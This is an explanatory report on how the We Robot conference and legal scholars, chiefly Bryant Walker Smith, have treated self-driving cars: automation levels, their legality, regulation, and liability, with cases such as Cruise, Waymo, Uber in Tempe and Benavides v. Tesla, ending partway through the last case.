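# Self-driving cars at the We Robot conference: law, liability and predictability

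## What is We Robot, and what has it asked about self-driving cars?

We Robot is an annual conference on the law and policy of robots, usually held over two days with workshops beforehand. Lawyers, engineers, philosophers and social scientists discuss papers there on subjects from military drones to care robots. Self-driving cars have been among those subjects since the conference's second year.

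A. Michael Froomkin, a law professor in Miami, founded the conference in 2012, according to *We Robot*, the University of Miami School of Law's page on the conference's history. In its plans for the 2020 meeting, the University of Ottawa (2020) also called the late Ian Kerr, a member of its faculty, one of the founders. A later University of Ottawa (2020) announcement called Froomkin and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, co-creators. The conference has since moved among law schools in the United States and Canada, and it met in Berlin in April 2026. The next meeting is in Oxford in April 2027. The hosts call it the fifteenth in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *We Robot 2027*, although one meeting a year since 2012 would make it the sixteenth. The uncounted year is probably 2024, which Miami lists only as "We Robot Europe".

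At We Robot, expert discussants present most of the papers, rather than the authors. The organisers explained in We Robot's *Program* (2019) that they post the papers online a month ahead and ask everyone to read them. The discussant opens the session with a summary and critique, the authors reply briefly, and audience discussion takes up most of the time. Discussants already opened most sessions at the first conference. Froomkin warned in his blog post *We Robot 2019* (2019) that people who had not read the papers would not be ready to participate fully.

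The meeting is small and selective. The 2022 conference in Seattle drew 170 participants, according to The Columbian's *The AIs are here* (2022), and the organisers of the 2019 programme accepted under 20% of proposed papers. Reviewers see authors' job titles but not their names because, according to the call for papers in Boston University School of Law's *We Robot 2023* (2023), purely blind review had sometimes left the committee unable to tell whether applicants had the breadth to carry out an ambitious proposal.

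We Robot papers are often drafts, and the final versions can come out years later. Madeleine Elish's "Moral Crumple Zones", on how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a nearby human, opened the 2016 conference, and *The Algernon problem* (2019) still described it as "newly published". Participants also publish a good deal of work that they never present there. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, gave a We Robot paper on injury claims but published his study of whether automated driving is lawful elsewhere.

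### Who is driving: the levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving systems into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, by how much of the driving they do and what they leave to the human.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help at most | Drives |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
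| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Supervises at all times |
| 3 | Does all the driving, under set conditions | Takes over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving, under set conditions, and can reach a safe stop unaided | Need not take over |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a human could | Need not take over |

The important line is between levels 2 and 3. Features at level 2 and below assist the driver, and the human using them remains the driver even with both hands off the wheel. Vehicles at level 3 and above are automated, which means the computer can do the whole task of driving at least some of the time. A driverless car is an automated vehicle operating with no one in it who is responsible for driving, even if it carries passengers.

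Level 3 is difficult because the driver may stop watching the road but must still take over when the system signals. Clark, Stanton and Revell, in *Conditionally and highly automated vehicle handover*, treat the handover of control at levels 3 and 4 as a weak point, since someone who has not been driving knows less about the car's surroundings. In a Stanford experiment reported in Popular Science's *New study*, the car drove itself to the start of a 15-second course, and 22 drivers then took over for a straight stretch and a lane change. The researchers concluded that people may not take back control smoothly. With so few drivers and so short a course, the experiment can show that the problem exists but not how often it would cause a crash.

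### Who makes the rules, and who pays

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles, and the states regulate drivers and traffic. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for new vehicles and can order manufacturers to recall unsafe ones. The states license drivers, register cars and write the traffic code. This division worked well enough while the driver and the vehicle were separate. A computer that drives falls under both federal and state regulation, because it is a piece of equipment that does what a licensed human used to do.

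In practice, both levels of government make rules for automated vehicles, as Calo pointed out in Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director on the Fast-evolving Regulatory Landscape for Robots* (2022). State rules can be quite detailed. Washington's legislators considered three bills in 2022, one of which would have changed what self-certifying companies must tell the state's Department of Licensing and ended their duties to report their vehicles' moving violations and to notify police before testing. None advanced, according to the AV Work Group's *The Washington Autonomous Vehicle Edition* (2022).

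Courts settle claims for injuries, mostly under state law, and two bodies of law matter most here.

Negligence is legal fault for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person has to show that the other party owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it and caused the injury as a result. A typical example is a driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message.

Product liability is the legal responsibility of makers and sellers for harm caused by defects in a product's manufacture, design or warnings. A cracked brake line in one car is a manufacturing defect, while brakes too weak for the weight of every car of that model are a design defect. A person injured by a manufacturing defect generally does not have to prove that the maker was careless. Claims about design and warnings often depend on what a reasonable maker would have done, which makes them similar to negligence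 claims.

### Cars on the programme, 2012 to 2021

No title at the first conference mentioned cars. The closest paper in We Robot (2012) was F. Patrick Hubbard's, on liability for physical injuries from "sophisticated robots". Cars came up a year later at Stanford. According to Robohub's *We Robot* (2013), Smith's "Human Factors in Robotic Torts" had its own session there, with Josh Blackman, another law professor, as commentator.

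The same conference had a second paper on cars, in a panel on military robots with Kenneth Anderson, Matthew Waxman and Peter Asaro. "Programming Robotic Decisions with Potentially Lethal Outcomes" compared self-driving cars with autonomous weapons and considered how regulation should change as both became more capable. In both cases, a programmer decides in advance how a machine will behave when somebody may die, and no human makes the choice at the time. But killing someone is nearly always a failure for a car, while it may be exactly what a weapon's operator wanted. Rules about whom a weapon may target therefore have no close equivalent for cars, though questions about testing and reliability carry over better.

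To judge by the titles, no paper in the next two years was about self-driving cars. The only vehicles in We Robot (2014) were drones. The hosts of the 2015 conference put driverless cars in the headline of their announcement, University of Washington's *R2-D2 to driverless cars* (2015), and asked who would be liable if one crashed into a person, but no paper title in Tech Policy Lab's *Watch We Robot 2015* (2015) addresses that question. Kristen Thomasen drew lessons for drones from the history of car regulation that year. Karen Levy and Tim Hwang asked a question more directly relevant to cars, which was whether the law should regulate how a machine appears to people separately from what it can do. One of their examples was a rule that electric vehicles must make an audible engine noise for safety.

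In 2016 the organisers gave cars their own session, "Hot Topic: Autonomous Vehicles" (We Robot, 2016). Harry Surden, a law professor at the University of Colorado, and Mary-Anne Williams, of the University of Technology Sydney, argued that people nearby may be unable to predict what a computer-driven car will do. Françoise Gilbert, a lawyer in Palo Alto, and Raffaele Zallone, of Bocconi University in Italy, covered recent legal developments on connected cars. Dan Siciliano of Stanford was the session's discussant, according to the video recap in Robohub's *Considering the future of law and robotics* (2016).

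A connected car exchanges data with its maker, with other vehicles or with equipment along the road. It need not be automated, since a human can do all the driving while the car sends its location to a server. Connection therefore raises questions of privacy and security whether or not the car is automated. Automation adds to them because an automated vehicle has to record its surroundings to drive. Chelsey Colbert returned to these questions in 2018 with a paper on data protection for autonomous vehicles. The paper was presented in the same session of short talks as Levy's "RoboTruckers", on the threat AI poses to low-wage work, according to Stanford Law School's *We Robot 2018* (2018). The workshop the day before also had a group on automated vehicles in litigation.

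### Handing over the wheel

Participants at the 2019 conference discussed what automation does to the person inside the car. *Through the Handoff Lens* (Goldenfein, Mulligan and Nissenbaum, 2019) was part of a 12 April panel on handoffs between robots and humans, where Elish led the discussion. The paper's subtitle at the time was a question about whether autonomous vehicles are "no-win for driver-passengers". Wendy Ju joined as a fourth author on the later journal version.

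Goldenfein and colleagues begin by noting that technology companies, car manufacturers and researchers describe quite different futures and call them all autonomous vehicles. They separate fully driverless cars, advanced driver assistance and connected cars, and argue that each has its own ethical and political consequences for its users. A "handoff", as they define it, is a transfer of control from one part of a system to another, where the parts can be people, machinery, software or regulation. They argue that a handoff also changes the other parts of the system, although it is usually justified on the grounds that the new part performs the same function as the old one. When a computer takes over the steering, the human's role changes, and with it the human's privacy, autonomy and responsibility. Much of this, they argue, depends on the interface between the person and the car.

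Self-driving cars that get their occupants to the same place can differ in how they affect blame, control and privacy. If the manufacturer keeps the steering wheel, the person behind it can override the computer, but can also be blamed for failing to. If the manufacturer removes it, the passenger avoids that blame but loses nearly all control over how the car drives. A driver assistance system that has to check whether the human is paying attention may need a camera pointed at the driver's face, which would reduce the driver's privacy.

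This is a good argument against treating "the self-driving car" as one product with one set of merits, but it does not show that any version is a bad trade-off. Many passengers might gladly give up control in return for fewer crashes, and how many fewer is a factual question that cannot be settled by analyzing values.

Two other papers that year looked at autonomous vehicles from perspectives other than the passenger's. Mason Marks wrote about sharing public space with autonomous delivery vehicles. Abby Everett Jaques wrote "Why the Moral Machine is a Monster", about an online experiment that asked the public whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash.

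In 2020 Jason Millar and Elizabeth Gray wrote about fairness between travellers. Their paper, first titled "When Packets are People", compares travellers to the packets of data that the internet carries. People have long argued over whether internet carriers may favour some traffic, and the same argument could arise about travellers if software controls how they move through a city. Smith was the discussant, according to the University of Ottawa's *Papers discussed as part of the virtual edition of We Robot 2020* (2020).

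Two of the fourteen main papers in We Robot's *Program* (2021) were about vehicles. Katie Szilagyi, Millar and two colleagues examined liability for driver assistance together with automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too readily. Thomas Gilbert and Roel Dobbe treated fleets of autonomous vehicles as public infrastructure, and the organisers introduced their subject as the political implications of such vehicles.

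### Fewer cars since 2021

From 2018 to 2021, every conference had at least one paper on road vehicles or automated travel. No title in the programmes for 2023, 2025 or 2026 mentions either subject. The closest paper in Boston in 2023 was by Millar and Caitlin Heppner, on principles for testing safety-critical robots and AI in public. Windsor Law's *We Robot 2025* (2025) has sessions on farm robots, AI companions and facial recognition. The Berlin programme, We Robot (2026), lists fifteen papers, and those on accountability concern AI agents and robots in general.

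Leaving aside 2017, 2022 and 2024, the number of papers with self-driving cars in their titles has fallen from between one and three a year to none. A couple of accepted proposals would reverse that drop, and the conference had already gone without such a title in 2012, 2014 and 2015. Counting titles also misses papers that use cars as an example. Questions about fault still come up at the conference. In Berlin, Veronica Paternolli and Calo argued for applying negligence to agentic AI, meaning software that carries out tasks on its own.

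## Is it legal for a car to drive itself, and who decides?

In the early 2010s, newspapers and Wikipedia described self-driving cars as illegal on most American roads. Smith looked for a law that prohibited them and did not find one. He circulated his results in 2012 and published the final version, *Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal in the United States*, in 2014. It examines whether a treaty, the federal vehicle standards and the vehicle codes of all fifty states allow a computer to steer, brake and accelerate a vehicle on a public road without real-time human input.

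Smith starts from the principle that everything is permitted unless the law prohibits it. In a 2013 summary of the study, posted under the same title, Smith concludes that automated vehicles were probably legal already, so Nevada, Florida and California had regulated them rather than "legalized" them, as reporters believed. Nevada required special registration for the vehicle and its operator, while neighbouring Arizona, where a similar bill had failed, required nothing.

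This presumption matters because the vehicle codes hardly mention computers. Someone who thinks the codes authorise only the human driving their drafters had in mind could read that silence as a ban. Smith's reading is more usual in American law, but under it a lot depends on the meaning of a few old words, above all "driver" and "control".

### "Driver" and "control"

One of the more serious legal obstacles to self-driving cars is the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, which requires every vehicle to have a driver who is "at all times ... able to control" it. The United States is a party to the treaty, which has the same legal force as an act of Congress, so no U.S. state can repeal it.

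Smith argues that a car probably meets the requirement if a human can intervene in its operation, because someone is then able to control it. This argument covers the research cars of 2012, and the 2014 article relies on it. The 2013 summary also considers a car with nobody behind the wheel. Smith argues that this car would probably comply too if it performed at least as safely, reasonably and lawfully as a human driver. It would then be under control, whether its legal driver was a human, a computer or a company.

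The second answer is weaker because it treats control as how well the car is driven, rather than as a power somebody has. A drunk driver has that power but drives badly. The convention also defines a driver as a "person". A company can be a legal person but a computer cannot, so a driverless car fits the treaty best if a company is driving it.

Smith predicted that the technology would affect how the treaty was read more than the treaty would affect the technology. He was right in the United States, where driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several states. Other countries were less willing to rely on interpretation. The parties to the later Vienna Convention, which has similar wording but does not bind the United States, added an article that took effect in July 2022. It treats the driver requirement as met when an automated driving system complies with the applicable technical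 and national rules.

Smith found that the federal safety standards did not generally prohibit automated vehicles, with the possible exception of one rule on emergency flashers. But this mainly helps manufacturers that add a computer to an ordinary car. A manufacturer that wants to leave out the brake pedal needs either an exemption or a different standard. One kind of exemption was limited to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer in any twelve months. Smith's *Model Federal Automated Driving Law* (2017) proposed lifting that cap for vehicles at least as safe overall as others, and automatically exempting vehicles that only a computer can drive from rules about equipment that only a human driver needs.

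NHTSA has since begun changing the standards themselves. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the requirement for manual brake pedals in driverless vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). That would help Tesla sell its Cybercab, a robotaxi planned without traditional controls. The agency is also considering changes to the mirror requirements.

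State codes are messier because they assume a licensed human who can exercise judgment. The clearest example was a New York rule, quoted in Stanford CIS's *Are Autonomous Cars Even Legal?*, that no person may operate a moving vehicle without "at least one hand" on the steering mechanism.

Suppose a woman sits behind the wheel while the computer drives, and a rule requires any person operating a car to keep a hand on the wheel. If she is operating the car, she can comply by resting her hand on the wheel as it turns by itself, because, as Smith points out, she does not have to steer. If no person is operating the car, the rule does not apply and she could sit in the back, a reading Smith considers arguable. If the company is operating the car, the rule would either ban the car or make no sense, because a company is a legal person but has no hands.

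### Why only "probably"

Rules like New York's are one reason Smith's title is cautious. The law may require a human in an automated vehicle to do more than the technology needs. The District of Columbia, for example, required a driver's "full time and attention", and its new law on autonomous vehicles left that unchanged. Even where no traffic rule applies, a court might find the person in the vehicle negligent.

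The other reason is that the most important rules are vague. Vehicle codes require drivers to be "reasonable" and "prudent". A human driver decides what that means on the spot, and somebody judges the decision afterwards, if at all, whereas an engineer decides in advance for every car running the software. Smith asked whether an automated vehicle need only match a reasonable human driver or whether "governments, courts, and consumers" would expect more. No legislature can settle this alone, because engineers determine what a vehicle can do, customers decide what they will accept, and regulators and juries judge the results.

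A self-driving car can be legal without being ready for unsupervised use. Robohub published Smith's account of a broadcast discussion in which the host asked why driverless cars were not on sale if the technology existed. Smith replied that nobody had designed the research vehicles to operate unsupervised at a reasonable level of risk in a full range of conditions, or shown that they could.

### Who answers for the computer

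If a car runs a red light with no human driving, the police still need someone to hold responsible. Smith's *Model State Automated Driving Law* (2017) makes the automated driving system the "exclusive driver and operator" while it is driving. Because a computer cannot pay a fine, the draft adds an "automated driving provider". To register a vehicle, this person or company warrants to the public that the vehicle's automated operation is reasonably safe.

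Without a provider, the owner cannot register the vehicle. The provider has to insure it against harm to other people regardless of fault, and is liable as a driver would be when it breaks traffic law. Someone who merely rides in it needs no driving licence. (What makers owe people who are injured is a separate question, which the next section covers.)

The draft doesn't specify which company this will be. A carmaker, a software developer or a fleet operator could volunteer. A Georgia bill, HB 248, instead named the manufacturer as the sole driver, as Smith explained in *Georgia and Virginia legislation for automated driving and delivery robots*. This approach is simpler, but it works poorly when one company builds the car and another writes the software.

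Smith's draft is more forgiving than ordinary traffic law in one respect, because it requires the provider only to take "reasonable steps to ensure reasonable compliance" with the rules of the road. A human who runs a red light usually cannot escape the ticket by proving that she was careful. There is a case for some flexibility, since a car stuck behind a broken-down truck may have to cross a solid line to get past. But the wording would also let a company argue after every violation that it had taken reasonable steps.

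By 2026 Smith had shifted his focus from the system to the company. His *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* (2026), for a Senate committee hearing, rejects the terms "self-driving" and "driverless". In his view, the companies that develop and deploy these vehicles are their drivers, acting through both software and human staff.

Smith concludes that regulators should ask whether the company deserves trust. After a crash, investigators can assess how a vehicle performed if they have good data, but establishing its safety beforehand is much harder, and doing it directly takes millions of miles of driving. The company's integrity is the best available proxy for safety. A trustworthy company explains what it is doing and why it believes that is reasonably safe. It markets only what it believes to be safe, admits its failures and makes up for them.

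This proxy relies on a judgment about a company's character. An honest company can still write bad software, and a polished safety report doesn't prove that a company is honest. The proxy also fits poorly with federal law, which requires vehicle safety standards to be "stated in objective terms". NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that he wanted manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether their vehicles comply, and a test of trustworthiness could not provide that certainty. Such a test is more plausible as a condition for a permit, alongside performance tests, than as a replacement for them.

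### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

A crash in San Francisco tested the argument. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise soon gave regulators and a few reporters footage as proof that the human driver, who had fled, hit the woman first. According to Smith's *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (2026), Cruise neither showed nor mentioned the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired gave a somewhat more favorable account, finding that employees had tried to play the full video to officials over a poor internet connection and then failed to point out what it contained.

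California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

The Cruise case is good evidence that candour matters. A human driver had started the accident, and Cruise might have kept more of its standing with the state if it had volunteered the whole story. The case is weaker evidence that officials can judge a company's trustworthiness in advance, because less than two months before the crash, California's Public Utilities Commission, which decides whether robotaxis may charge fares, had allowed Cruise to expand its paid service in San Francisco.

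Smith also expects companies to learn from each other's failures. After the Cruise crash, he assumed that every developer would find a way to detect what was under its cars. Cars run by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, later killed a cat and then a dog, and the circumstances made him doubt that assumption.

### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in every state must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to let children on or off. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so. In Austin, Texas, cameras on the buses recorded about twenty violations between August and early December 2025. The school district asked Waymo to stay off the road while children were getting on and off, and Waymo declined. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles that December to update their software, but the district kept reporting violations afterward.

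Since 2017, Texas law has treated the owner of the automated driving system as the operator for traffic offences, whether or not anyone is in the car. The district could therefore send its citations to Waymo.

California was less prepared. When police in San Bruno saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they had no driver to ticket, so they let the car go. Since July 2026, a state law has allowed officers to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice is not a fine, but it may matter more than one because the department also controls the company's permit.

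Traffic tickets are designed for individual drivers. A fine of a few hundred dollars may make a person more careful, but it is too small to matter to Waymo, and every car running the same software can make the same mistake. A federal recall covers the whole fleet. So federal regulators now also treat illegally passing a stopped school bus, which used to be a matter only for the states, as a vehicle defect.

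Smith's model law would have made Waymo answerable if it was the registered provider. It is less clear whether Waymo had broken the law. After the first violation, the company could have said it had taken reasonable steps. That would have been harder to argue after the twentieth, when it had already tried one repair and refused to keep its cars away from the buses.

### Britain and the United Nations

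Britain has put much of this into one statute, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that is responsible for how it drives. A person in the driving seat who may have to take over is a "user-in-charge", and cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator is responsible for overseeing the vehicle.

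The Act requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. It also comes close to Smith's idea of trustworthiness, because the company must be of good repute, and withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime for the company and its senior managers. That offence would fit the facts of the Cruise case rather well. The system is largely untried because the government planned to bring it fully into force only in the second half of 2027.

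Since 2021, common United Nations rules have covered cars that keep their own lane on motorways. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a much broader draft regulation on automated driving systems, with a vote by its parent forum planned for June. The draft requires tests, an audit of how the company manages safety, and monitoring once the vehicles are on the road. This fits Smith's view of safety as a continuing commitment better than a single test before sale would.

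### One set of rules or fifty

In the United States, the argument is mostly about which government should make the rules. Hubbard and Starger (2025), in *The Collision Course Between Outdated State Laws and Automated Vehicles*, call state law an "incoherent patchwork". Most states have done nothing on their own to prepare, and a minority have passed inconsistent reforms. An automated truck crossing three states could be subject to three different definitions of its driver. Legislators in 25 states introduced 67 bills on self-driving vehicles in 2025, according to Governing's *States Move Swiftly to Regulate Self-Driving Cars as Technology Advances* (2025).

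Those bills do not necessarily conflict with federal rules. A Maryland proposal avoided duplicating or contradicting NHTSA's standing order on crash reports, according to Reason Foundation's *Maryland House Bill 1295 establishes a balanced policy for automated driving systems*. That order, which NHTSA relaxed in 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles and driver assistance. Hubbard and Starger want federal officials to develop best practices with the states, not override them, and to pay states to adopt those practices, as happened with commercial driving licences.

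The SELF DRIVE Act, which a House subcommittee took up in January 2026, would be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of automated vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The bill would cover automation levels 3 to 5, require manufacturers to prepare a safety case (a documented argument that the vehicle is safe), and override some state law.

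Smith wants more federal regulation but opposes this kind of override, which lawyers call preemption. He doubts that it would even produce certainty, and he asked the senators twelve questions about the bill's wording, including whether a state could still require the equivalent of a driving licence for an automated driving company and whether the bill's protection for injury claims had gaps. Courts have struggled with much simpler language. The Supreme Court once held that federal law blocked a claim against a carmaker for leaving out an airbag, but later allowed a claim over a missing shoulder belt, although the federal standard had given the manufacturer a choice in both cases.

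Smith also argues that local officials know things that companies and federal agencies miss. In December 2025 a power cut disabled traffic signals in San Francisco, and Waymo's cars added to the gridlock because the company's remote staff could not keep up with the cars' requests for help. A year earlier, a federal advisory committee that included Smith had warned of much the same failure, drawing on the experience of people who deal with these vehicles.

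Firefighters have a similar complaint. They sometimes need to move a stalled robotaxi, and Smith wants them to have manual controls for this, but the House bill could prevent states from requiring such controls. Morrison told companies in July 2026 that interference with emergency crews was "not acceptable". Later that month Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to set national standards on such interference, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). Uniform rules can reflect local experience if the people writing them consult fire departments.

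The better argument for leaving the states alone is that there are no federal standards yet for how competently automated vehicles drive. In September 2026 the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* promised the first ones, along with more consistency between states, and NHTSA hopes to finish its standards before the president's term ends in January 2029. The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2023) had told a House committee that barring states from regulating driving behaviour during a wait of several years would be worse than the existing lack of limits, and that still seems right. NHTSA could order a recall in the meantime, but it does not issue driving permits, so it could not have suspended Cruise's as California did.

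## Who is responsible when an automated vehicle injures someone?

A person hit by an automated vehicle has to claim damages, because a fine or a suspended permit doesn't compensate them. Smith's 2013 We Robot paper, "Human Factors in Robotic Torts", was about what the law might require of the seller. According to a press account in Stanford CIS's *Rise of robots means rethinking our laws*, Smith explored whether selling products like Google's driverless car places "longer and higher" legal duties on the company. A longer duty would continue after the sale, and a higher one would require more care.

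Josh Blackman, who commented on the paper, was more worried about delay. The news site CNET quoted him as saying that the longer the technology takes to reach the market, the more people die. Blackman (2013) wrote in *The Threat To Robo-Cars* that he was fairly sure he had been talking about regulatory hurdles, but that the quotation was close enough. His point holds for a car that crashes less often than human drivers do, but a lawsuit saves lives if it keeps a car that crashes more often off the road.

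### What a seller knows and can do

Smith (2013) argued in *Proximity-Driven Liability* that sellers' duties, both at the time of sale and afterwards, could grow. The Georgetown Law Journal published the final version in 2014.

Carmakers used to know little about a car after a dealer sold it. A connected car can report its faults and location, carry a message to whoever is driving, and accept new software. Smith calls this combination of information, access and control "proximity". Courts decide what reasonable care requires partly by asking what a company could foresee and how much a precaution would have cost. Proximity makes more harm foreseeable and precautions cheaper, so existing rules would require more of the seller even if no legislature changed them.

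What a company knows also widens the group of people to whom it owes care. Smith imagines a supplier of digital maps that knows from its own data that children on one block have strung a zipline across the street at the height of a truck. The children are not its customers, but the supplier could hardly call an accident there unforeseeable.

The effect is clearest in warranty law. If a seller has reason to know what a buyer needs a product for, and that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgment, the seller implicitly promises that the product will suit that purpose. An online shop may make this promise to a customer who searched for "gluten-free soup" and bought the first result, whereas a supermarket makes no such promise about gluten to an anonymous shopper who picks up a tin. Sellers can usually disclaim the warranty, so this point probably matters less for car accidents than Smith's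 other claims.

Claims over defective design and warnings depend more on what the maker knew or should have known when it sold the car. If data from cars already on the road show unusual braking, the maker should learn of the problem before it sells the next batch. A bystander hit by one of the later cars could then have a good claim, even if a bystander hit by an identical car sold a year earlier does not. Duties that continue after the sale could help the person hit by the earlier car.

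By the time Smith wrote, more than thirty US states had adopted some version of post-sale duties for manufacturers, mostly duties to warn, but courts had repeatedly refused to make manufacturers update products they had already sold. The leading exceptions came from aviation, where manufacturers advised customers about maintenance and overhaul for years after the sale. A carmaker that can send software to every car it has sold has a similar continuing relationship with its customers. Smith adds that an update may count as a new sale, in which case a court would judge the software by what the company knew when it sent the update.

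Negligent enabling, which makes a company liable for helping somebody else do harm, is the most speculative of the claims. Courts have allowed such claims against a woman who financed a car for a relative she knew was an alcoholic and had no right to drive, and against a service station whose employees sold fuel to a visibly drunk driver. A carmaker might be in a similar position if it can see a customer misusing a feature and can switch that feature off.

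### A warning to 100,000 cars

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* is a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It does not bind courts. Smith and Neznamov (2019), in *It's Not the Robot's Fault!*, call any Restatement "at most an influential characterization" of the rules common among the states. Under section 10, a reasonable seller would give a warning after the sale if four conditions hold:

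1. The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
3. A warning can reach those people effectively, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Suppose a maker learns that the lane-keeping feature in 100,000 of its cars fails in low sun. The figures in this example are invented. If the maker does nothing, the fault will cause ten injuries costing $200,000 each, or $2 million. Assume that a court would call the risk substantial and that drivers don't know about it.

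It is doubtful whether the rest of the test is met if the maker has to warn owners by post. The maker has the names of the original buyers, but many of them have sold their cars. Tracing the current owners and writing to them costs $5 a car. The letters reach 60,000 owners, and one in ten stops using the feature in low sun, which protects 6% of the cars. The maker could argue that the burden outweighs the benefit.

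The maker can show a message on the dashboard without knowing drivers' names or addresses. The message reaches 95,000 cars, and half the drivers act on it because they see it when they switch the feature on. A software update reaches the same cars and the driver doesn't have to do anything, but the maker has to develop and test it.

| Method | Cost | Cars protected | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
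| Letters | $500,000 | 6,000 | $120,000 |
| Message in the car | $50,000 | 47,500 | $950,000 |
| Software update | $600,000 | 95,000 | $1,900,000 |

The message satisfies all four conditions, so the maker should send it. The update is also worth its cost, but section 10 requires only a warning, so an injured person would still have to persuade a court to recognise a duty to update. The 5,000 cars out of reach are what Smith calls a "last-mile problem". Warning the last few people may remain expensive even when warning most people is cheap, and states may differ on whether a seller owes those last few anything.

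Carmakers can already repair cars remotely on a large scale. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot, its driver assistance system, did too little to keep drivers attentive, and it sent the remedy as a software update. But Tesla acted after a NHTSA investigation, so the recall doesn't show that courts would have required the update.

### Liability as a reason to keep watch

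Smith also argues that companies unable to predict their liability may respond by keeping closer control of their products, because unpredictable liability is hard to price or insure. They could, for example, lease cars for a few years or charge drivers each time they use automated driving. Either arrangement would give the companies more information and control, which could add to their duties again.

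Robotaxis fit this prediction fairly well, since Waymo runs its own fleet and sells rides. But liability may not be the reason, because costly sensors and constant maintenance would favour a fleet anyway. Companies could instead respond to the risk of liability by collecting less data or making products that they cannot update. Smith suggests that courts might treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge and a lack of remote updates as a design defect, but a company's lawyers might reasonably expect courts to do neither.

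### Can a maker foresee what a learning machine will do?

In *Sophisticated Robots* (2014), the published version of his 2012 We Robot paper, Hubbard argues that existing American law strikes an appropriate balance between compensating injuries and encouraging innovation. He rejects fundamental changes such as no-fault insurance schemes or immunity for makers.

*The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence* (Karnow, 2013), a We Robot paper by the California judge Curtis Karnow, suggested that negligence and strict liability would probably be insufficient for truly autonomous robots. Both depend on what somebody could have foreseen, and a machine that learns may do things its maker could not have foreseen.

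Responsibility depends a lot on how precisely the maker has to foresee the accident. Nobody can list every mistake a learning system will make, but a maker can expect it to misread some scenes. Smith's example is sunlight glaring off snow, which might confuse an automated vehicle in ways that are "generally but not specifically predictable".

Under the Restatement, courts generally assume that a maker knew the risks of using its product in foreseeable ways. A jury may then weigh the danger against the cost of changing the software, without counting the cost of discovering that the change was needed. Smith considers this position untenable and expects courts to move towards either plain negligence or strict liability.

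Until they do, the rule helps injured people, and Karnow's gap looks smaller for cars than for general-purpose robots. Running someone over is a kind of harm people expect from cars, even if the particular error that caused it was new.

### Blaming the nearest human

When a human is at the wheel, makers have had the simpler defence of blaming that person. Elish's "Moral Crumple Zones", which Rebecca Crootof of Yale discussed at the 2016 conference, according to Robohub, named this pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, protecting the system, despite having had only limited control over what it did.

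On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up too late. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off when Uber's computer was driving, and had cut the crew from two operators to one.

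Arizona prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

This is close to what Elish described, although watching the road was Vasquez's whole job and the Board named her failure to do it as the probable cause. The Board also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency. People are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely requires intervention, so a company that relies on them to do it can foresee lapses. "Driving Into the Loop", the 2021 We Robot paper by Szilagyi, Millar and colleagues, deals with the same excessive trust among ordinary drivers.

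Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, so no court decided how to divide the fault between the company and its operator.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury divided responsibility for a crash in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Model S ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was severely injured.

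McGee bore considerable responsibility. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was using Autopilot on a kind of road that Tesla warned against in its instructions, and had pressed the accelerator to exceed the 45 mph limit. He had also ignored so many warnings that the car had disabled Autopilot 23 times in three months, including once on that trip. Each time, he could restore it by shifting into park and then into drive.

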